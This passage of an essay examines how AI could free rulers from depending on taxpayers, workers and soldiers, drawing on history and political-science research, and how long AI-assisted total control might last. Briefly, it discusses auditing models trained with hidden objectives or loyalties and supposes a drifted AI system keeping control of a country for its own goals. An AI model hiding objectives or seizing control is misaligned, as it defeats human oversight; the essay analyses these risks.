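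Outsiders otherwise depend largely on the companies' consent, though they sometimes get deep access. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's hacking safeguards switched off. In the same month, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. That appointee might uncover a loyalty hidden in a company's AI, but would be badly placed to stop a president who wanted AI loyal to himself.

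How much auditors can find depends on what they can access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

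## Taxes, labour and mass armies as reasons to share power

Ministers, generals and engineers can threaten a ruler because they work close to him. Most people never get near him, yet over the past two centuries rulers have given many of them the vote. One explanation is that rulers wanted tax revenue, another is that they wanted soldiers, and a third is that they feared a revolt. If machines did the work and the fighting, rulers would need far fewer taxpayers and soldiers, and might also have less reason to fear a revolt.

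### Taxpayers who could leave

Around 1910, Mubarak Al-Sabah, the ruler of Kuwait, raised his taxes on the pearl trade. Several leading merchants sailed to Bahrain with their boats and crews, and he cancelled the new taxes to get them back. Jill Crystal, who describes the episode in *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), explains that the ruling family depended on these merchants for its income.

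Robert Bates and Donald Lien argued in 1985 that the more easily people can move or hide what they own, the more a ruler gains by getting their consent before he taxes it. A ruler who needs money quickly may also get it faster by asking than by seizing it. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years, then summoned it in 1640 because he needed money to fight the Scots.

Some modern evidence suggests that taxation makes people demand more of their government. Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which the provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People there became about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government. The experiment doesn't show that the government gave them anything in return. Michael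 Ross (2004) compared 113 countries and found that higher taxes alone didn't make a country more democratic, but taxes that rose relative to public services did.

The tax argument explains why rich people got parliaments better than it explains why poor people got the vote. In the 1820s, poor British households paid duties on beer, soap and candles, and hardly any of them could vote. Unlike the rich, they couldn't bargain by threatening to move away.

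### Soldiers and the vote

Poor men had bargaining power when a state needed them to fight. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued that inequality depends on the military participation ratio, the share of the population that a state uses for war. A state has to treat its young men better if it needs most of them to fight than if it can rely on a few armoured horsemen and neglect everyone else.

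Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, measured the share of the population that thirteen great powers mobilised between 1600 and 2000. Napoleon's France mobilised at most about 2.7%, because an army of millions would have starved on the march. Railways made it possible to feed such an army, and France mobilised more than 15% in the First World War. On average, an extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers in wartime. Armies shrank again once states could hit distant targets precisely, although this second finding disappears without the two world wars. On this account, the great powers needed mass armies for only about a century.

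Whether the soldiers got anything in return for their service is a separate question. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) estimates how likely a country was to extend male suffrage in a given year if some of its men still couldn't vote.

| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

The jump in wartime suggests that governments traded votes for military service. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and abolished the property requirement for male voters in 1918. Canada gave the vote in 1917 to everyone in its armed forces, including nurses. Fear of armed men coming home was probably not the main reason, because it should have led to wider democratic reforms just after wars, and Ingesson and colleagues found no such pattern. Conscription also had no effect on votes for women, as one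 would expect if governments were rewarding military service.

These estimates rest on only 47 extensions of the vote, and few of those can have come from countries that were using conscripts in a war. The vote can also give people very little power. All German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871, but the emperor still chose the chancellor.

### Why a frightened elite might give up power

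Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why an elite that fears a revolt may not be able to prevent it with payments alone. In their model, the poor can revolt only in certain years, for example during a slump. The elite will share its income in those years but has no reason to continue once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Giving them the vote solves the problem because they can then set taxes themselves every year.

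Suppose that full redistribution is worth 10 a year to each poor person, that a revolution would bring each of them 6 a year after all the destruction, and that people value next year's income at 90% of this year's. Over the long run, the vote is then worth 100 and a revolution 60. If the elite pays only in dangerous years, and each future year has a probability q of being dangerous, its promise is worth

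10 + 90q.

When q is 10%, the promise is worth only 19, so the poor revolt unless they get the vote. Above about 56%, the elite can keep its power by paying the poor whenever they threaten to revolt. At 80%, for example, the promise is worth 82. A well-organised working class may therefore get benefits instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

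The model leaves out the difficulty of organising a revolt, which Kuran thought important. It also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been granted. Still, British history fits the model reasonably well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and in the decades after the later reforms inequality fell and taxes rose.

Nobody can directly measure an elite's fear of revolution, so *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) uses revolutions in neighbouring countries as a proxy, since these would alarm an elite whatever was happening at home. It found that each additional revolutionary event abroad raised the odds of a suffrage reform by 75% in Europe between 1820 and 1938. If the chance of reform in a normal year was 3%, it would rise to about 5%. This is good evidence that fear played a part, though reform may also have spread because people admired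 it.

Deliberate power-sharing may not have been the usual cause of democracy, however. In *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman (2020) reviewed all the democratisations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate decisions to share power help explain at most about a third of them, and that in the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes. AI could give rulers better information and more obedient servants, so they might make fewer such mistakes.

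### When a concession is worth its price

All three explanations imply that a ruler concedes when he expects to lose less by conceding than from the strikes or revolt that could follow if he refuses. Suppose his revenue is 100 a year and the workers demand rights that would cost him 10. If he refuses, there is a 50% chance of a general strike that would wipe out half of that year's revenue from labour. His expected loss is a quarter of what labour brings in, so he concedes if labour brings in more than 40.

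A refusal may also make a revolt more likely. If the ruler values staying in power at 400, each extra percentage point of risk of losing it lowers his expected payoff by 4.

| | Labour supplies 80 | Labour supplies 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from strikes alone | 20 | 2.5 |
| Strikes, plus a 2-point higher risk of overthrow | 28 | 10.5 |
| Strikes, plus a 0.2-point higher risk of overthrow | 20.8 | 3.3 |

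The ruler always gives in when labour supplies 80. When it supplies 10, he can ignore the strikes, but giving in is still slightly better for him if refusing makes his overthrow noticeably more likely. A ruler who no longer needs people's work may therefore keep making concessions as long as they can threaten him in another way.

The ruler can also use force. In Aidt and Jensen's model, an elite shares power only if repression would cost it more. If the ruler in the example could break the strike for 6, he would do so even if labour supplied 80 of his 100.

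### Hitler, Stalin and the people they needed

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union depended on mass labour and mass armies as heavily as any states in history. Around 17 million men served in Germany's armed forces during the Second World War, and more than 30 million people served in the Soviet Union's. Neither regime shared power with its soldiers or workers. Anyone who argues that needing people forces a ruler to give them rights has to explain these two cases.

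The German government did make concessions to its workers, but it gave them money rather than political power. In September 1939, it abolished extra pay for overtime, nights and Sundays. Absenteeism rose, and within about three months the government had restored the bonuses. The workers had no unions to ask for more, because the regime had destroyed them in 1933. By 1944, the regime had brought in more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them by force.

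Workers thus have power over a ruler who depends on them only if they can withhold their work together. Millions of workers who each fear the police have much less leverage than a few hundred merchants with boats. This is why atomisation was useful to both regimes, and why people can lose their bargaining power long before a machine can do their jobs.

But coercion was inefficient. The Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, held about 2.5 million prisoners when Stalin died in 1953. Prisoners generally produced much less than free workers, according to *The Economics of Forced Labor* (2003), a collection edited by Paul Gregory and Valery Lazarev that draws on the system's own archives. This was partly because they were hungry and ill. Camps also needed guards and fences that an ordinary factory didn't, and foremen falsified output figures to meet their targets. More than 100,000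 prisoners dug the White Sea–Baltic Canal in under two years, and thousands of them died, but it was too shallow for most seagoing ships.

Camp managers tried to get more work out of prisoners by offering larger rations, early release and, from 1950, wages. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors cancelled many of the camps' construction projects and announced an amnesty for about 1.2 million prisoners. Forced labour was inefficient, but Stalin could tolerate the waste, and the camps had given him gold, timber and nickel from places where few people would choose to live.

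Machines would remove much of this burden. They don't need bonuses or early release, and they don't work slowly out of resentment. A Soviet planner had to choose between paying free workers and wasting prisoners, but a ruler with enough capable machines would not have to do either.

### Living off oil

Oil states are the closest existing test of what happens when rulers don't depend on citizens' work, because a few thousand workers can pump enough oil to pay for a government. In Kuwait, oil money freed the ruling family from depending on the pearl merchants. According to Crystal, the merchants gave up most of their claim to political power and received a share of the new wealth. Kuwait later had an elected parliament that often defied the government, until the emir suspended it in 2024.

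In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Ross found that countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and religion. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such comparisons prove little, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil and was a monarchy before anyone found oil there. They followed individual countries over time, some from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over the oil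 industry in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, they found that oil had made democracy less likely since about 1980.

This reply seems right, since oil can free a ruler from depending on his subjects only if he receives the money. But Menaldo has since argued that the causation may be reversed, because weak states that can't collect taxes turn to oil. The evidence that oil helps existing autocracies survive is now fairly good, though not conclusive. There is much less evidence that oil destroys democracies. David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark (2014) found that dependence on resources made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no clear effect on whether democracies survived.

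Oil wealth doesn't determine how a ruler treats his people, either. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to the threat of revolt. The sultan was fighting a rebellion in the south when he began to build schools and clinics.

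Oil is an imperfect stand-in for AI because oil states still need many workers and soldiers. The richest Gulf monarchies met part of this need by bringing in foreign workers, who far outnumber citizens in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. These workers can't vote, and the government can deport them if they strike. Citizens share in the oil money, so the foreign workers' position shows more clearly what can happen to people whom a ruler can easily replace.

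### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for what they think would happen if AI could do most human work. Governments and companies would earn their money from AI, as oil states earn theirs from oil, and would lose their financial reason to educate, employ or look after people. A government would no longer gain future taxpayers by funding schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

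They expect this curse to be worse than the oil curse. Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries partly because demand for oil may fall, whereas AI would keep improving and wouldn't run out. AI could also replace soldiers and officials, which oil can't do. They therefore doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, since a government with automated surveillance and armed drones could stop a rebellion early. In the table above, that would cut the ruler's extra risk of overthrow from 2 points to 0.2.

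Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which people might still live comfortably on welfare payments or investments but lose their influence over what the economy produced. In the harsher version, AI companies would outbid them for land and energy, and even necessities would become too expensive. Judging by the oil states, both outcomes are possible, and which one occurred would depend heavily on who controlled the government beforehand.

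The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* extends the argument to war by connecting the rise of democracy with weapons that made large numbers of ordinary men useful in battle. It suggests that cheap smart weapons may reverse this, in which case a state could be militarily strong without its people's support.

One reader objected that pikemen and guns had challenged mounted knights by about 1500, centuries before most people could vote. The railway fits the timing better, but Russia had railways and a huge conscript army and remained an autocracy. Another reader argued that democracy came from soldiers who were skilled and organised enough to make demands, such as the citizen infantry of Athens, rather than from untrained masses. That argument can better explain why Stalin's conscripts gained so little power.

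Other readers doubted that robots could hold territory. A hostile population can sabotage mines, power lines and data centres, so a ruler would still need people to accept his authority unless he was willing to kill or expel them. This is a serious practical objection, but the threat of sabotage offers little protection against a ruler like Stalin, who deported whole peoples from their homelands during the Second World War.

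### What might protect people anyway

Existing institutions are one reason to doubt that people would lose everything, because rights can outlast rulers' reasons for granting them. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and by 2025 its oil fund held more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Most pensioners no longer work and many pay little tax, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote.

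But pensioners live among working people, who expect to grow old themselves and could strike on their behalf. If nobody's work mattered, people would have only their votes to defend the right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson assumed that this right was permanent because a group that tried to take it back would lose by it. The intelligence curse would reduce that loss. Hadshar adds that elections might continue but have little influence, because an economy run by AI could change enormously between them.

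Broad ownership of capital might help too. If ordinary people owned AI companies and data centres, they would receive the income that once went to wages. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget. Shareholders depend on the government to enforce their property rights, and unlike workers, they can't strike. Ownership would therefore protect people from poverty more reliably than it would protect them from a ruler who wanted to take their shares. It would protect them better if it included real control over the companies, or over the power stations and machines that the companies need.

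Slow automation would give people time to build such protections while they still had leverage. The few workers whom machines couldn't replace, such as electricians who wire data centres, would become more valuable, but a ruler could afford to buy off such a small group.

### How far the labour market has moved

By late 2026, AI had noticeably affected some workers, but most people's work was as necessary as before. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August that they had found no widespread displacement of American workers, but that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not explain the whole gap, since technology companies also overhired during the pandemic and then cut back. If AI does explain most of the gap, employers are so far using it mainly to avoid hiring beginners.

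Labour's share of income has fallen, but AI probably explains little of the decline. Kulveit and colleagues cite a US share of about 60%, fairly stable for over a century. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, using a narrower measure that covers only nonfarm businesses, put the share at about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Most of that decline came between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before companies could use language models.

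Government budgets are even further from the scenario. Income and payroll taxes on individuals supply more than four fifths of US federal revenue. Some of that is tax on investment income, so labour's share is perhaps two thirds. In the earlier example, strikes alone would no longer make a concession worthwhile for the ruler once labour supplied less than 40 of the ruler's 100, though that threshold depends on invented probabilities.

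Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplied about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A large shift from wages to AI profits would show up in these figures, but governments could change their behaviour before it did. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms stop investing in skills once they expect machines to replace workers. A finance minister who expected the same could start cutting university budgets while workers were still paying most of the taxes.

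## How long total control lasts

A ruler who no longer needed most people's work could ignore their demands, but he could still lose a war, and he would eventually die. Of the five regimes that came closest to total domination in the twentieth century, two lost control through military defeat and two softened after the ruler's death. The fifth, North Korea, has neither been defeated nor softened after a ruler's death.

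| Regime | Most extreme controls | What ended or softened them | What happened to the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | Defeat in war | Fell with the defeat |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–1979 | Vietnamese invasion | Lost the capital, fought on as guerrillas until the late 1990s |
| Soviet Union | about 1929–1953 | Stalin's death | The Communist Party ruled until 1991 |
| China | 1949–1976 | Mao's death | The Communist Party still rules |
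| North Korea | 1948 to the present | Nothing so far | The Kim family still rules |

### Two defeats

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodian communists under Pol Pot, emptied the cities within days of taking power in April 1975. They also abolished money and markets. Between 1.5 and 2 million of the country's nearly eight million people died. The regime also raided villages in Vietnam, which had a far stronger army. Vietnam invaded in late December 1978 and captured the capital about two weeks later. It installed a government whose leaders included several Khmer Rouge officers who had fled Pol Pot's purges.

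The economist Bryan Caplan thinks Nazi Germany could have lasted much longer. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he points out that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and that his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. A more cautious Hitler would probably have stayed dictator for life.

A cautious Hitler is hard to imagine, though. He had wanted to conquer land in the east since the 1920s, and Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that by 1939 rearmament was straining the German economy so badly that Hitler had reason to fight sooner. Both Hitler and Pol Pot attacked countries that could destroy them. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a ruler whom nobody dares to contradict is more likely to make such mistakes. Caplan notes that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler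 was about to invade.

### After Stalin and Mao

Stalin's successors had personal reasons to end the terror. In October 1952, Stalin had denounced two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, before the party's Central Committee. In January 1953, the press accused a group of mostly Jewish doctors of murdering Soviet leaders, which looked like the start of another purge. Stalin died in March. His colleagues soon dropped the case against the doctors, and in December they executed Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief they most feared.

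Khrushchev later released most of the remaining political prisoners and denounced Stalin's crimes. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, they let him retire on a pension. He reportedly told Mikoyan that nobody would have dared to suggest retirement to Stalin, and that ending this fear was his own achievement. His successors stopped public discussion of Stalin's crimes but did not bring back mass killing or large-scale slave labour. The party kept power for 38 years after Stalin's death.

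In China, Mao's colleagues arrested his widow and three of her allies within a month of his death in September 1976. Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had twice removed from office, was the leading figure by the end of 1978. Deng let peasants farm for themselves and gave ideology a much smaller part in daily life, but he kept the party's monopoly on power, which it still has half a century after Mao's death. The camps in Xinjiang show that the softening was reversible.

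### How elites lost faith

Caplan thinks the Soviet and Chinese systems changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. They could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and senior officials saw this most clearly because they were allowed to travel. Caplan rejects the explanation that the systems had stopped working, because communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

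Several reformers fit this account. Alexander Yakovlev, who helped design Gorbachev's reforms, had spent ten years as ambassador to Canada. Deng visited Japan and Singapore in the autumn of 1978, just before his reforms began. Boris Yeltsin toured a Houston supermarket in 1989 and later wrote that the visit had made him despair for the Soviet people.

But economic trouble mattered more than Caplan allows. Growth in the Soviet Union had been slowing for years, and the fall in oil prices in 1985 and 1986 cut its income from exports just as Gorbachev was starting his reforms. Travel also doesn't reliably produce reformers. Pol Pot studied in Paris, and Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland.

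### North Korea

The Kim family has ruled North Korea for 78 years and passed power from father to son twice. Kim Il Sung presented his son Kim Jong Il as his successor in 1980, fourteen years before the elder Kim died, so the son had time to put his own men in place. Kim Jong Un had little more than a year of public preparation before his father died in 2011. He had his powerful uncle executed in 2013, and operatives killed his half-brother with a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017.

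A hereditary ruler has little reason to denounce the father on whom his claim to rule depends. North Korean officials also have more to lose from their government's collapse than Soviet officials did. Many Soviet officials kept their careers or grew rich after 1991, but if the North Korean government collapsed, South Korea would probably end up in charge, and its courts might try the North's officials.

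North Korea's regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, which supports the claim that misery alone doesn't bring down such a government. But its controls weakened for a time. When the state could no longer supply rations, people survived by trading in illegal markets, and officials took bribes to allow it. Smugglers brought in South Korean films. The government has since tightened its controls, and a law passed in December 2020 allows the death penalty for distributing such films.

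North Korea has kept its population more isolated than almost any other country. Caplan thinks this strategy can work for a few generations but must eventually fail, because a country that cannot borrow ideas falls so far behind that foreigners can remove its government at little risk. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, but since its first nuclear test in 2006, nobody has been able to overthrow its government at little risk. North Korea has also always had a powerful neighbour that preferred its government to the alternative.

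### What happens when a dictator dies

Stalin and Mao make succession look like the weak point of dictatorship. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) tested this idea in *When Dictators Die*, using all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarised the results for Good Authority.

| | After a death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
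| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |

The second column makes death look safer than it is, because the other exits include coups and revolutions that themselves ended the regime. It is fairer to compare the first year after a death with the years that follow. About 13% of regimes fell in the first year. Survival then dropped from 87% to 76% over four years, or about 3% a year. A death therefore seems to raise the risk of collapse about fourfold in the first year, but most regimes survive it.

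When a dictator dies, the people around him have usually chosen to support rather than challenge him, and they keep their privileges only if they quickly agree on a successor. Strong parties make this easier. Among highly personal dictatorships, 22% collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions. When a regime fell, another dictatorship usually replaced it. Only about 4% of the 79 deaths led to democracy by the following year.

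In these figures, what followed Stalin and Mao counts as continuity because the Communist Party stayed in power both times. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, whose work on autocratic breakdown underlies much of this research, distinguish a leader's fall from a regime's. When a leader loses power, his own group, democratically elected leaders or another autocratic group may replace him. This classification doesn't record whether prison camps stay open.

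Repression often eases after a long-serving autocrat leaves power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied autocracies other than monarchies between 1992 and 2019. Repression tended to rise towards the end of a long-serving leader's rule and to fall in the five years after he left, most of all when he had ruled for at least twenty years and concentrated power in his own hands. Part of this fall may be a return to normal after an unusually harsh period. Democracy followed only 24% of exits by leaders who had ruled that long, and only 8% if the leader was also at least 65 and ruled personally. In Uzbekistan, for example, when Islam Karimov died in 2016 after 25 years as president, his prime minister took over, freed a number of political prisoners and largely ended forced labour in the cotton harvest, but didn't allow a real opposition.

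A change of ruler is therefore much more likely to end extreme controls than to end the regime that imposed them. A new ruler can relax the terror and stay in power, and he often gains by relaxing it because the terror also threatens his colleagues.

### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime has the same chance of collapse every year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − yearly risk)ⁿ.

A yearly risk of 5% leaves an 8% chance of lasting 50 years, while a risk of 0.5% leaves 78%.

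| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

Fixing a single weakness helps less than one might expect. Suppose war contributes 2 percentage points of the 5% yearly risk, succession 1.5 and everything else 1.5. A ruler who eliminated the succession risk would cut the yearly risk to 3.5%, which raises the chance of lasting 50 years from 8% to only 17%. To reach 78%, he would have to remove nine tenths of the total risk.

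Solving succession matters much more for the survival of extreme controls, such as terror, than for the survival of the regime itself. Suppose a regime has a 1% yearly risk of collapse and changes rulers after 25, 50 and 75 years, and that each new ruler has an even chance of keeping the terror. The regime has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but the terror has only about a 5% chance, because it must also survive all three successions, and the odds of that are one in eight. If the ruler never died, or if each successor were certain to share his aims, the terror would be as likely as the regime to last.

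### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime must either let its future leaders see the outside world and risk their losing faith, as Gorbachev did, or isolate them and fall behind its rivals. The dilemma would disappear if there were no freer countries left, because a world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Orwell's *1984* describes a variant in which three totalitarian states fight each other forever. Their leaders would have no freer country to envy, and the war would help keep up their followers' fervour.

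Technology could also weaken the dilemma. Caplan doubts that better surveillance of the public would make much difference, since jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep Soviet citizens afraid after Stalin. He thinks the real threat is hidden sceptics inside the party, and suggests that a future regime might screen officials with brain scans or genetic tests. It might also extend the ruler's life. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak condition.

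AI surveillance, like brain scans, could be used to find officials with hidden doubts. By his own account, Gorbachev told his wife the night before he became leader in 1985 that the country could not go on living as it was. They were walking in the garden because they avoided serious conversations indoors. Thirty years of AI monitoring of every senior official's conversations might have exposed him long before then. But hidden sceptics would learn to be careful everywhere. Somebody would also still have to decide which doubts were disqualifying, and the people making that decision in 1985 had doubts of their own.

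Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted that this involved guesswork (Econlib, 2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes the obstacles. A regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. If the steps were independent and it had a 30% chance of completing each of the four, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. But whatever let a regime dominate the world would probably also help it suppress resistance, so the true figure could be much higher.

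### Could AI preserve a ruler's goals?

Francisco Franco, Spain's dictator, groomed Juan Carlos de Borbón to succeed him and in 1969 had him swear loyalty to the regime's principles. That December, Franco assured Spaniards that everything was tied up, and well tied up. He died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 Spain had held free elections and adopted a democratic constitution, with the support of Juan Carlos, who was now king.

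Lock-in means that nobody inside or outside a political order can change it for a very long time. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky admitted that his main argument that AI could keep societies stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy". Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made the case much more carefully in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AI able to do all human mental work would make it possible to preserve detailed goals without loss, and to build institutions that pursued those goals for millions of years. They claim that this would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military power supported such an institution, but they do not predict that anyone will build one.

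Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with the fact that an AI model is a file, which a computer can copy exactly. A person can't pass on his mind to his heir, but a copy of an AI model would respond to a given situation just as the original would. This is an advantage over any human successor, but an exact copy can still face situations that nobody foresaw. The Soviet Union carefully preserved Lenin's writings and printed them in enormous numbers, but Gorbachev quoted them in support of his reforms. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that an AI system could store far more than a text, perhaps even a detailed simulation of the ruler's mind, which it could consult about hard cases. Nobody knows how to make such a simulation, and the ruler himself might have had no settled view on a question that arose a thousand years after his death.

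Files also decay, and AI systems that keep learning may change. To correct errors, the institution could keep several copies and let the majority decide. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of developing a particular error between checks, at least two out of three will have it with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03%.

With five copies, the chance that a majority has it falls to 0.001%. The same method could work for AI systems in use if copies checked one another and the institution reset any that had drifted.

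This is convincing for random errors, but a vote or a reset would preserve any fault in the original, such as a hidden loyalty or a slight misunderstanding of what the ruler wanted. Resetting also discards what a system has learned. The institution would then face a version of Caplan's dilemma, because it would fall behind any rival if it never learned but might drift if it did.

AI also introduces a new risk, a fault shared by all its copies, which can undo much of the stability it adds. If AI cut the yearly risk from human causes from 5% to 0.5% but added a 1% yearly risk of a shared fault, the total would be about 1.5%. The regime's chance of lasting 50 years would then be 47%, compared with 8% without AI and 78% with AI but no shared fault. Even if such a fault ended the ruler's plan, it might not free anyone, since a system that had drifted from his goals could keep control of the country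 to pursue its own.

### Rivals, partners and second thoughts

Even a faultless AI system could lose a war, so lock-in requires that no outsider can defeat it. This condition might hold if one power had already outgrown the rest of the world. Caplan thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep a monopoly on it for long enough, because modern communications spread ideas quickly. He was too confident, because data centres don't spread as quickly as ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across several democratic countries, which would leave more than one power able to resist.

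A locked-in state might also survive among rivals if it could defend itself, which would require keeping up with their weapons. Foreign prosperity undermined communism partly because officials who saw it lost faith in the system. AI officials wouldn't lose faith this way, so foreign prosperity would affect only the ruler and any other people who still held power.

The ruler could change his mind as well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's institution lasts only if nobody can alter its goals, including the ruler who chose them. Dictators rarely give up discretion, and a ruler who did so could not correct a mistake in his instructions. If he kept the power to change them, the institution's goals could change whenever his did. A long life would give him more time to reconsider, and somebody might steal or inherit his credentials. He could keep that power while he lived and have the system lock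 its goals at his death, but his entourage would then have a strong reason to influence him in his last years.

A small group would find it harder still to agree on what to lock in. Ten controllers could write down a division of power and have the AI enforce it, which would give them the independent enforcer that Svolik thought dictators and their allies lacked. But each would want to keep the others' engineers away from the system, and each would know that an ambiguous clause might bind his descendants forever. They might prefer to postpone the decision, which would allow the kind of quarrels that have ended many other regimes.

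There have been too few cases of total control to show how long it would last. Caplan treats the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as essentially one observation, since each government's fall helped bring down the next. North Korea's 78 years don't prove that such regimes are durable. Even if each of the five most controlling regimes had faced a 5% risk of collapse every year, there would have been a 9% chance that at least one of them lasted that long. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly risk below one in 1.4 million, and no record of human government could show a risk that small. Claims about lock-in on that scale therefore depend almost entirely on what engineers could build. Past collapses are equally weak evidence that an AI-run regime would fall, since most of them involved rulers who died or officials who changed their minds.
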